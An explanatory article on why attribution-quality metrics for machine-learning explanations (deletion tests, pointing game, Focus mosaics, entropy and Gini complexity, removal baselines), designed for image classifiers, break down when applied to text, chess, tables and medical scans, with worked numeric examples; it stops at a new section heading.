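# Why interpretability metrics built for one domain fail when moved to another

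## What is an explanation metric, and what was it built for?

An explanation metric is a formula that scores the quality of an explanation of a machine-learning model's output, or of the method that produced the explanation. These explanations are mostly attributions, which are lists of scores for how much each feature contributed to one output. A feature is whatever unit of the input receives a score. An attribution drawn over a picture as a heatmap is called a saliency map. Researchers designed most of the common metrics for image classifiers and later applied them to other domains. A domain is a kind of input together with its task, such as chess or credit scoring from a table.

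What counts as a feature depends on the domain. In a photograph, it is a pixel or a small patch. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier also detected a cow. When they computed an attribution for the "cow" output, the high scores were on a black sheep. In a sentence, the features are words or tokens (the word fragments that language models split text into). One film review in *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reads "it's a charming and often affecting journey", and an attribution for the output "positive" might put most of its weight on "charming" and "affecting".

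The natural features of a chess position are the pieces, though one could also score all 64 squares. If a program recommends a knight move that attacks the enemy king and queen at once, the knight, king and queen should score high, wherever they stand on the board. In a table, each row describes one case and each column is a feature. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

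### Where the scores come from

Gradient methods use the derivative of a model's output to measure each feature's importance. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how steeply a class's score changes with each pixel and took the size of that slope as the pixel's importance. The slope describes only tiny changes, so a very important feature can score near zero where the model's response is locally flat, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

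Occlusion is a cruder method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The more the output falls, the more important the covered part is.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off random subsets of features, runs the model on each altered input and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the inputs closest to the original. Each feature's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The features are words in text and superpixels in images. Superpixels are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME switches off by turning them grey.

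Shapley-value methods apply a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's score is how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time to an empty input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods share one additive form and proposed Shapley-based scores, called SHAP values, as the quantity such methods approximate.

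Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all need something to put in place of a missing feature. This baseline value can be black, zero, a mask token or a column mean.

### Why anyone needs a metric

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. For an ordinary model, researchers can't check which attribution is right without already knowing how the model arrived at its output, and then they wouldn't need the attribution. They can check attributions in cases with a planted ground truth, which they build so that they know in advance which features the model must use.

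Looking at a heatmap does not help much in judging an explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that when a heatmap looks wrong, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Their review found 362 publications that propose a metric or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups.

Most metrics for attributions fall into four families. Faithfulness metrics measure how well an attribution reflects what the model used, usually by changing the input and recording the output. Localisation metrics measure the share of an attribution that falls inside a marked region, such as the outline of an object. Complexity metrics favour attributions that concentrate on few features, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to read. Robustness metrics measure whether similar inputs get similar attributions. The strict version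 requires a constant $C$ such that $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le C \lVert x - y \rVert$ for any two inputs $x$ and $y$, where $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for $x$.

Only faithfulness metrics compare the attribution with the model's behaviour. A method that ignores the model and always marks the centre of the picture would be perfectly robust and as concentrated as an attribution can be. It would also do fairly well on localisation. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) found that pointing at the centre scored 69.5% for hitting the target object in PASCAL VOC07, a standard set of photographs, while gradient maps scored between 76% and 79.3%.

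Localisation metrics measure something closer to plausibility, which is how well an attribution matches what people think the evidence is. An attribution can be completely implausible and still be faithful to the model. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled animals "wolf" whenever there was snow, and LIME's explanation of a misclassified husky marked the snow. The explanations were useful, since 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before seeing them and 3 did afterwards.

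The same attribution, however, scores badly against the outline of the dog. This is a failure of the metric, because the explanation method worked. An attribution that neatly covered the dog would have received a perfect score despite being false. A low score may therefore mean that either the method or the metric failed, and much of the trouble with moving metrics between domains is telling which one did.

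### The deletion test

The best-known faithfulness metric avoids human judgement by removing features in order of attributed importance and recording how the model's output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should drop early when the most important features are removed first, and later when the least important are removed first.

Write $f$ for the model's output, $x^{(0)}$ for the untouched input and $L$ for the number of removal steps. Let $x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}$ be the input after the $k$ most relevant features have given way to baseline values (MoRF stands for "most relevant first"), and $x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}$ the input after the $k$ least relevant have. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the two scores are average drops in output, and the third quantity, ABPC, is the area between the two curves:

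$$\text{MoRF} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}})\right)$$

$$\text{LeRF} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}})\right)$$

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}})\right) = \text{MoRF} - \text{LeRF}$$

A good attribution has a high MoRF, a low LeRF and a high ABPC. Take a model that simply adds up four features, which contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 to a full score of 1.0, and suppose that removing a feature removes exactly its contribution. With the features in the correct order:

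| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, most relevant first | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Drop, most relevant first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Output, least relevant first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Drop, least relevant first | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Gap between the two outputs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 |

An attribution that swaps the top two features gets scores of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.24. Reversing the whole order gives 0.34, 0.66 and −0.32, and random orders average 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The scores depend only on the order of the features, so an attribution of 50, 3, 2 and 0 gets the same scores as the true contributions.

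The largest attainable gap also depends on the model. If a single feature accounted for the whole score of 1.0, a perfect attribution would reach a gap of 0.60. If all four features contributed 0.25 each, every removal order would give a gap of zero, and a perfect attribution would do no better than a random one. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced these measures in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, acknowledged that the gap reflects the combined quality of the attribution, the model's scoring function and the removal procedure.

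On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Li and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, scored only slightly higher on MoRF than removing pixels in random order (0.628 against 0.599). Their scores on the gap were much further apart (0.424 against 0.008). Random removal probably scored so well on MoRF because deleting pixels anywhere soon turns a photograph into an off-manifold input, one unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output then falls whether or not those pixels mattered. The ranking of methods also depended on the formula. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline input to the real one, beat Grad-CAM on MoRF (0.709) but lost to it on the gap (0.377).

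### Built for photographs

The common metrics date from 2015 to 2018 and were built for image classification. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, began with handwritten digits. They flipped the highest-scoring pixels from black to white or the reverse and recorded how fast the output for the correct digit fell. Flipping the top pixels of a three turned it into an eight. Digits suited this test because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. The researchers expected difficulty with photographs, because a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. They also chose not to judge explanations against the digit's outline, because the empty space to the left of a three is evidence that it is not an eight.

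Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping to colour photographs in the same year, under the name region perturbation. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, until they had replaced 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They averaged the result over 5,040 images from each of three collections. They also compared the file sizes of the heatmaps, an early complexity metric, because they believed that a good heatmap should be sparse. But they warned that evidence for a class need not be concentrated in one part of the image.

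The pointing game followed in 2016. Zhang and colleagues counted a hit when the highest point of a saliency map fell on the target object and a miss otherwise. They wanted to find objects in crowded scenes, a reasonable goal for a heatmap but a different one from faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues objected in 2018 that if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, scoring against a box around the car penalises an attribution that correctly includes the road. They proposed deletion and insertion instead. Deletion is the area under the class probability curve as important pixels are removed, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

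Samek and colleagues described their techniques as applicable to any input that a neural network can process, and Dembinsky and colleagues leave the data format out of their classification because they judge most metrics to be independent of it. As far as the formulas go, this is right: the deletion test contains no pixels. But someone who runs it on a chess position or a loan application still has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place and which output to record. Practice with images supplies ready answers, and they carry five assumptions:

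1. The evidence is compact. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to show where the object is, and both localisation and complexity metrics reward attributions that gather in one spot.
2. Neighbouring features belong together, so that a square patch or a superpixel is a sensible thing to remove as a unit.
3. Some blank value is harmless: it takes away a feature's information and leaves an otherwise ordinary input.
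4. Features are many and interchangeable. One patch in the region-perturbation experiments covered 0.157% of the image, so no single removal decided the result and each step was comparable with the next.
5. There is one output to explain, normally the score of a single class.

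## What if the evidence is not one compact object?

Localisation metrics score an attribution only by where it lies, and complexity metrics only by how concentrated it is. These scores measure quality only if the true evidence has the shape that the formula rewards. Evidence in photographs often doesn't have that shape, and in other domains there may be no reason to expect it.

### Agreement with an outline

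Write $A_i$ for the score of pixel $i$, with negative scores set to zero, and let $G_i$ be 1 inside the marked region $G$ and 0 outside it. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, give these formulas for the pointing game, for overlap (known as intersection over union, or IoU) and for the share of attribution mass inside the region:

$$\text{Pointing game} = \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_i A_i \in G\right]$$

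$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{A}_i G_i}{\sum_i \left(\tilde{A}_i + G_i - \tilde{A}_i G_i\right)}$$

$$\text{Mass inside} = \frac{\sum_i A_i G_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Researchers average pointing game scores over many images. IoU needs a binary map, so the evaluator picks a threshold and sets $\tilde{A}_i$ to 1 for pixels above it.

Suppose a boat classifier takes 60% of its evidence from the boat and 40% from the water. The picture has 100 patches, and the boat fills 20 of them. A faithful attribution might give a score of 0.05 each to 12 boat patches and 8 water patches. The share of its attribution inside the boat's outline is 0.6, and its IoU with the boat is 12/(20 + 20 − 12), or 0.43. A false attribution that covers the boat evenly and ignores the water scores 1.0 on both metrics.

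The pointing game gives no clear result for the faithful map, because all 20 patches tie for the maximum. Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the region. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that this rule favours LIME and other superpixel methods, whose maximum can cover thousands of pixels, over pixel-level methods, whose maximum is usually a single pixel. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the superpixel methods' advantage.

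Researchers also choose how to mark the evidence. Karagoz and colleagues marked the same objects as filled regions, boundaries, boxes and points, and scored four attribution methods against each. When they switched from continuous maps to thresholded ones, the marking that suited a method best changed for three of the four methods on a set of chest scans.

Better conventions would not remove the basic problem, which we saw with the husky in the snow. All three formulas reward finding the object, but classifiers also use much besides the object. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained models on photographs with only the background left, and these models classified 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Recent models still use more than the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), all 35 models tested beat chance on images without the object.

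A model's prediction can depend more on the background than on the subject. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on video frames that put a person performing one action in front of the background of another. CLIP named the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the action associated with the background in 15.07%. A faithful heatmap for the latter cases would have to mark the background.

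Zhang and colleagues found a similar case when they introduced the pointing game. Their heatmap for "sink" highlighted the tap, and they listed this as a failure, explaining that taps and sinks often occur together. The heatmap did fail to locate the sink, but it may have correctly shown what the classifier had learned to look for.

A medical case shows how far localisation and faithfulness can come apart. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to sort brain scans into three tumour types. They then trained it again with an added term that rewards Grad-CAM heatmaps for staying consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The added term improved localisation but had no consistent effect on faithfulness:

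| Score | Ordinary training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Superpixel removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The ordinary network classified 94.87% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet only 3.21% of the heatmap's mass fell on the tumour. Either Grad-CAM failed or the network was using something other than the tumour. The second is quite possible, because earlier work found that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from anatomy and the choice of slice. The deletion score was also much better for pituitary tumours (0.07) than for the other two types (0.39 and 0.69), which suggests the marked pixels did matter. But a network that stops predicting "pituitary"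 whenever a scan is damaged would get the same score.

Overlap is a valid measure of the model when there is independent reason to trust the attribution. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares heatmaps with masks of the object and the background to separate CLIP's mistakes driven by the object from those driven by the background. The same overlap score can't also be used to evaluate the heatmap. Researchers still confuse these two uses. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity, alongside deletion and insertion. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports fidelity separately but still counts greater overlap with the object as an advantage of its method.

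### Mosaics instead of outlines

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, did away with the outline. They put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from the target class and two from other classes, and measured the share of positive attribution on the two target photographs:

$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R(\text{img}_1) + R(\text{img}_2)}{R(\text{mosaic})}$$

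Here $R$ is the sum of the positive scores in an area. An uninformed attribution gets 0.5 on average. The whole photograph counts as correct, so a heatmap that marks the water around a boat is not penalized. Evaluators need only class labels, and they don't have to blank anything out, since every part of the mosaic except the seams is an ordinary photograph. The metric still depends on a weaker assumption, that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class than in others.

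That assumption can fail too. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) discusses a version in which each class appears only once, so an even attribution over four photographs scores 0.25. One of the paper's grids contains two breeds of dog. The classifier processes the whole grid, so the dog in the lower right can raise the score for the breed in the upper left, and a heatmap that marks both dogs may be right.

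Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, compared mosaics of two similar mountain dog breeds with mosaics of cats and sports cars. Focus scores were much lower for the dogs. The cause could be poor explanations or a classifier that can't tell the breeds apart, so they recommend reading the scores together with the model's accuracy. They also found that an attribution gets a perfect score even if it consists of a single pixel in the right photograph.

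They also see a problem when a background occurs in only one class, because an attribution that marks it will score well. But if the classifier relies on that background, the high score is correct. The fault is in the classifier, which Focus was not designed to evaluate.

Rao and colleagues dealt with the similar dogs by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own final classification stage, so it can't affect the output for any other photograph. Any score on a disconnected photograph must therefore be an error, which gives the test a planted ground truth. They put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners of the grid and computed attributions for one of them. Grad-CAM marked both, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and so loses the information about which copy mattered.

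Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. On the ordinary grid, most of them put positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. DiFull therefore catches definite errors, but passing it is little evidence that a method finds the right pixels within a photograph.

Mosaics are also hard to use outside vision. Four photographs placed side by side form a larger picture, and many image networks accept pictures larger than those they were trained on. You can't join four chess boards into one chess position this way, or four loan applications into one row of a table.

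### Counting features without looking at where they are

Complexity metrics need no marked region, so they seem easier to move between domains. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) included three of them in LATEC, a large benchmark of attribution methods for images, 3D scans and point clouds. Let $d$ be the number of features, $a_i$ the score of feature $i$ and $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$ its share of the total. For the Gini index, $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest share.

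$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (2i - d - 1)\, p_{(i)}$$

$$\text{Effective complexity} = \text{the number of features with } |a_i| > \varepsilon$$

A concentrated attribution has low entropy, a high Gini index and low effective complexity. If $k$ features share the attribution equally and the rest get nothing, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the Gini index is $1 - k/d$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, which gives:

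| Attribution | Entropy | Entropy divided by $\ln d$ | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, even over all pixels | 10.82 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Image, even over 20% of pixels | 9.21 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Image, even over ten pixels | 2.30 | 0.21 | 0.9998 |
| Table, even over all ten columns | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Table, even over two of ten columns | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Table, one of ten columns | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

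Raw entropy can't be compared across input sizes. A value of 2.30 means extreme concentration in the image but none in the ten-column table. Dividing by the maximum, $\ln d$, doesn't fix this, because an attribution that covers 20% of the features still scores 0.85 for the image and 0.30 for the table. The Gini index is more consistent when the proportions are equal, but its maximum depends on the number of features. The most concentrated attribution possible over ten columns scores 0.90, the same as an image attribution spread over about 5,000 pixels.

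Effective complexity depends on both the threshold and the scale of the scores. With a threshold of 0.01, the even image attribution has an effective complexity of zero if the scores add up to one, because each pixel gets only about 0.00002. If the scores are scaled so that the largest is one, every pixel passes the threshold and the effective complexity is 50,176. Klein and colleagues used 0.01 for images and 0.001 for scans and point clouds, and they advise tuning the threshold for each dataset.

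None of the three formulas uses a pixel's position. A solid blob and a scatter of dots, each evenly weighted and covering 20% of the picture, both get a Gini index of 0.80 and an entropy of 9.21, though most people would call the blob simpler.

Klein and colleagues expected class-activation maps, such as the coarse blobs Grad-CAM produces, to count as simple. On images, however, Grad-CAM ranked twelfth of 17 methods for simplicity, while Integrated Gradients, which produces fine-grained maps, ranked third. The researchers warn that the metrics treat every pixel, voxel (the 3D equivalent of a pixel) or point separately, and so give better scores to methods that mark the fewest single pixels. They guess that this did less harm on the tiny images for which the metrics were first proposed. The three metrics agreed closely with one another, but none of them takes position into account, so their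 agreement is weak support.

Karagoz and colleagues use a measure that accounts for position. They cut the map into patches, compute the entropy of the scores within each patch as a fraction of its maximum, and average over all patches, counting empty patches as zero. A blob with uniform scores that exactly fills a fifth of the patches gets 0.2, while dots with equal scores spread over the whole picture, several in each patch, get 1. The measure distinguishes the blob from the dots only because it is built on the assumption that nearby features belong together.

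### When the right answer is long

Rewarding concentration causes problems beyond position. Suppose a credit model adds up ten columns and each contributes exactly a tenth of the score. The true attribution is even, so it gets the worst possible result on all three complexity metrics, while an attribution that puts all the weight on one column gets the best.

Similarly, a simple chess program might judge a position by counting material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. At the start of a game, 30 of the 32 pieces contribute to its calculation. The true attribution has an entropy of 3.10, close to the maximum of 3.47 for 32 features, so a low complexity score would suggest that the attribution had left something out.

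Something like this may have happened in Klein and colleagues' results for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. LRP ranked first for simplicity on images but did poorly on faithfulness. They attribute both results to LRP marking very few features, which leaves out important ones.

It is reasonable to expect sparse explanations when something is already known about the evidence. *How to Probe* (2025) notes that researchers have used entropy to judge explanations of genomics models. Proteins often bind to short stretches of DNA, so a model that predicts binding should probably rely on a few short stretches. We cannot assume the same of a credit model, whose evidence may be spread across many inputs.

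The usual reply is right that people have to read these explanations and that nobody can take in 50,000 numbers, but an explanation can be shortened after the attribution has been computed. Arias-Duart and colleagues, for example, kept only the five most relevant superpixels in each LIME explanation. A short explanation could also include how much it leaves out. In the chess example, the five most valuable pieces account for 42% of the total, and a reader who knows this will not mistake them for the full attribution.

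Complexity could still break ties between equally faithful attributions, but it is doubtful that these formulas measure what people find easy to read. Klein and colleagues see a gap between the metrics and human judgements of simplicity, and recommend new metrics or well-designed user studies.

### Do neighbours belong together?

Many faithfulness metrics remove whole patches or superpixels, or start from a blurred image, which assumes that neighbouring pixels share meaning. This suits photographs, because a single pixel carries very little information and the pixels around it usually show the same thing.

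Rao and colleagues found that blurring an attribution map can raise its localisation score a lot. They blurred Integrated Gradients maps over windows 257 pixels wide, on mosaics 448 pixels wide. With one network, the blurred maps beat Grad-CAM on the grid test. Blurring combines the scores of neighbouring pixels, which helps when those pixels belong to the same photograph, but it adds no new information about the network.

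The choice of group also favours some methods over others. Klein and colleagues found that occlusion ranked high under region perturbation, which works similarly, but lower under tests that remove features in finer steps.

They also had to redefine neighbourhood for other kinds of data. For 3D scans, they used cubes instead of squares. A point cloud is a list of points in space with no grid, so they replaced superpixels with 16 clusters, a number they chose by eye, and replaced blur with random noise. In one set of adrenal-gland scans, the segmentation could produce just two regions, the object and the background, so the removal test had almost nothing to rank.

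Tables have no natural neighbourhood at all. Suppose someone reorders the columns of a table of loan applications and retrains a logistic regression or a decision tree. Apart from chance variation in training, the new model gives every applicant the same output for the same reasons. Write $\pi$ for the reordering, $f$ and $f_\pi$ for the old and new models, and $\phi$ and $\phi_\pi$ for their true attributions. Then

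$$f_\pi(\pi x) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \phi_\pi(\pi x) = \pi\,\phi(x).$$

Reordering the columns by a permutation $\pi$ doesn't make the explanation $\phi$ any better or worse, so a metric $M$ should give it the same score, $M(\pi\phi) = M(\phi)$. If the score changes, the metric depends on which columns are next to each other.

Take a model that adds up six columns, which contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to a score of 1.0. A deletion test removes them in adjacent pairs, starting with the most important pair, and averages the drop in output over all steps, including the starting point. Reordering the columns changes the result:

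| Order of columns | Contribution of each pair | Drop after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.55 |

The model and the attribution are the same in both rows. Removing the columns one at a time would give an average drop of 0.69 in either order.

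Entropy, the Gini index and effective complexity also pass the shuffle test because they ignore position, which is why they did badly on images. The patch-based entropy that separated the blob from the dots fails the test. A metric that ignores position can therefore suit a table but not a photograph.

The argument still allows for groups of columns. Tables often spread one fact over several columns, such as a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, and it makes sense to remove those together. Such a group passes the shuffle test because it depends on what the columns mean, so reordering them doesn't change it.

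Patches can fail even where order matters. Scrambling the squares of a chess board would destroy the geometry of the game, but closeness is only a small part of that geometry. Suppose a white rook on a8 gives checkmate to a black king on g8, whose escape is blocked by its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Removing any one of those pawns or moving the rook one square down the board would let the king escape. A patch around the king includes the king and pawns but misses the rook, which is six squares away.

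## What does it mean to remove a feature?

Most models need an input of fixed size. An image classifier built for 224 by 224 pixels needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model built for ten columns needs ten entries. Every deletion test on such a model therefore has to replace the feature with another value, and the score depends on that replacement as well as on the attribution.

Some models do accept missing inputs. Vision transformers process a picture as a list of patches, so researchers can drop some patches, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) did. XGBoost, a popular program for building decision trees from tables, accepts blank entries. But such a model may still respond strangely to missing inputs if they were rare in its training data.

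### What can go in the gap

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) considered three substitutes for part of a photograph: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy. It offered them as rough approximations of a realistic edit of the scene.

Two more substitutes come from statistics. Both draw many replacement values and average the model's outputs. Marginal substitution draws the values from the feature's overall distribution in the data. Conditional substitution draws them only from cases that match the features still in place. Write $S$ for the features that stay, $\bar{S}$ for those that go, $b$ for a baseline value and $X$ for a random case from the data. In notation close to that of Sarpong and Commey, the output $v(S)$ with only the features in $S$ is:

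$$v_{\text{constant}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}})$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z \mid x_S)\, dz$$

In the last formula, $z$ runs over the possible values of the missing features. Each substitute rests on a different assumption:

| Substitute | Assumption |
|---|---|
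| Constant | The value carries no information for this model |
| Blur | The evidence is in the fine detail, and neighbouring features belong together |
| Noise | Random values form no pattern that the model responds to |
| Marginal draw | Any value of the missing feature can occur with the remaining ones |
| Conditional draw | Someone can estimate $p(z \mid x_S)$, and whatever the remaining features reveal about the missing one may stay |

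*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues how 26 explanation methods remove features. Some set them to zero, some blur them, and others train a separate model for each subset of features. A deletion test also removes features, so it can favour explanation methods that remove them the same way.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that the baseline, meaning whatever replaces a removed feature, can determine which attribution method scores best, even for linear models. Suppose a model computes $3x_1 + x_2$ for an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for the first and 5 for the second, so the second matters more. But adding noise to the first feature moves the output three times as far as adding the same amount to the second, so by that measure the first matters more. For a linear model,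 occlusion, Integrated Gradients and two related methods get the best deletion scores when features are set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, get the best scores when noise is added. On ResNet-50, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods also changed with the baseline.

This limits what a general formula can achieve. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) writes ten faithfulness metrics in one notation for images, text and tables, and proves that, under certain conditions, a single attribution would be optimal on all ten. But the notation has one symbol for "the input with these features removed", and the evaluator chooses whether to replace those features with noise, a baseline value or interpolation. The linear example shows that the optimal attribution can change with that choice. For this reason, *For Those Who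 Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores its insertion and deletion curves with two kinds of perturbation.

### A feature the model ignores

Marginal and conditional substitution can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed this with two features that always have the same value. Suppose a credit model has two yes-or-no columns, "owns a home" ($x_1$) and "pays property tax" ($x_2$). Half of all applicants have a 1 in both columns and the other half have a 0 in both. The model's output is simply $x_1$, so it ignores the tax column. For an applicant with a 1 in both columns:

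| Columns kept | Output, marginal | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Home only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The difference comes from the third row. Marginal substitution fills in the home column from all applicants, half of whom own a home. Conditional substitution uses only applicants who pay property tax, all of whom own one.

A Shapley value averages a column's contribution over both orders of adding the columns. With marginal substitution, the home column gets (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and the tax column gets 0. With conditional substitution, the home column gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, and so does the tax column, which the model never uses. Even if the columns agreed for only 90% of applicants, conditional substitution would still give the tax column 0.20.

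The deletion test has the same problem. With marginal substitution, removing the home column first immediately lowers the output, while removing the tax column first changes nothing. With conditional substitution, the output stays at 1 whichever column is removed first, so the correct ranking and its reverse get the same score.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal substitution because the question is how the model's output depends on its inputs, and setting one input by hand does not change the others. Covert and colleagues argue for conditional substitution because it is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability and it lets explanations measure the information in each feature. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes the argument that marginal values can mislead when features are highly correlated.

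Suppose a second model outputs $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The two models agree on every real applicant, and conditional substitution gives them identical attributions. Marginal substitution distinguishes them, but only by testing applicants who own a home and pay no property tax, and there are none in the data. If faithfulness means reflecting what the model used, marginal substitution is more faithful, but it relies on the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur.

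### When the input becomes strange

Removing a feature can produce an input unlike a neural network's training data, and the network's output may then have little to do with the evidence left in that input. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained enough information to classify most of them, so most of the original drop probably occurred because the first network hadn't been trained on such images.

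Removing features can also push a classifier's predictions towards a particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the classifier changed its answer to "healthy". A deletion test would have counted those patches as important. Predictions for masked scans generally shifted towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the centre, where tumours were most likely to be. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that such a bias could make LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

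Replacing a feature with a milder substitute creates fewer artefacts but also removes less information. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this trade-off for blur. A slight blur creates almost no artefacts but removes almost no information, while a strong one does more of both. Picard and colleagues found the same trade-off across the baselines they tested. Most of these baselines were not neutral either, because the network still confidently predicted a class for an image made entirely of the baseline.

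Insertion scores, which start from a blank or blurred image, ranked methods more consistently than deletion scores. But about 80% of the insertion score came from off-manifold images, so the stable ranking may mostly reflect which methods bring the network back to familiar inputs fastest.

One proposed baseline is an image optimised until the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, so that it carries almost no evidence for any class. It gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines, but each network needs its own, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

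Filling the gap with realistic content has a different problem. For the husky in the snow, a deletion test that follows the faithful attribution removes the snow. An image generator then uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score.

### The bird's head

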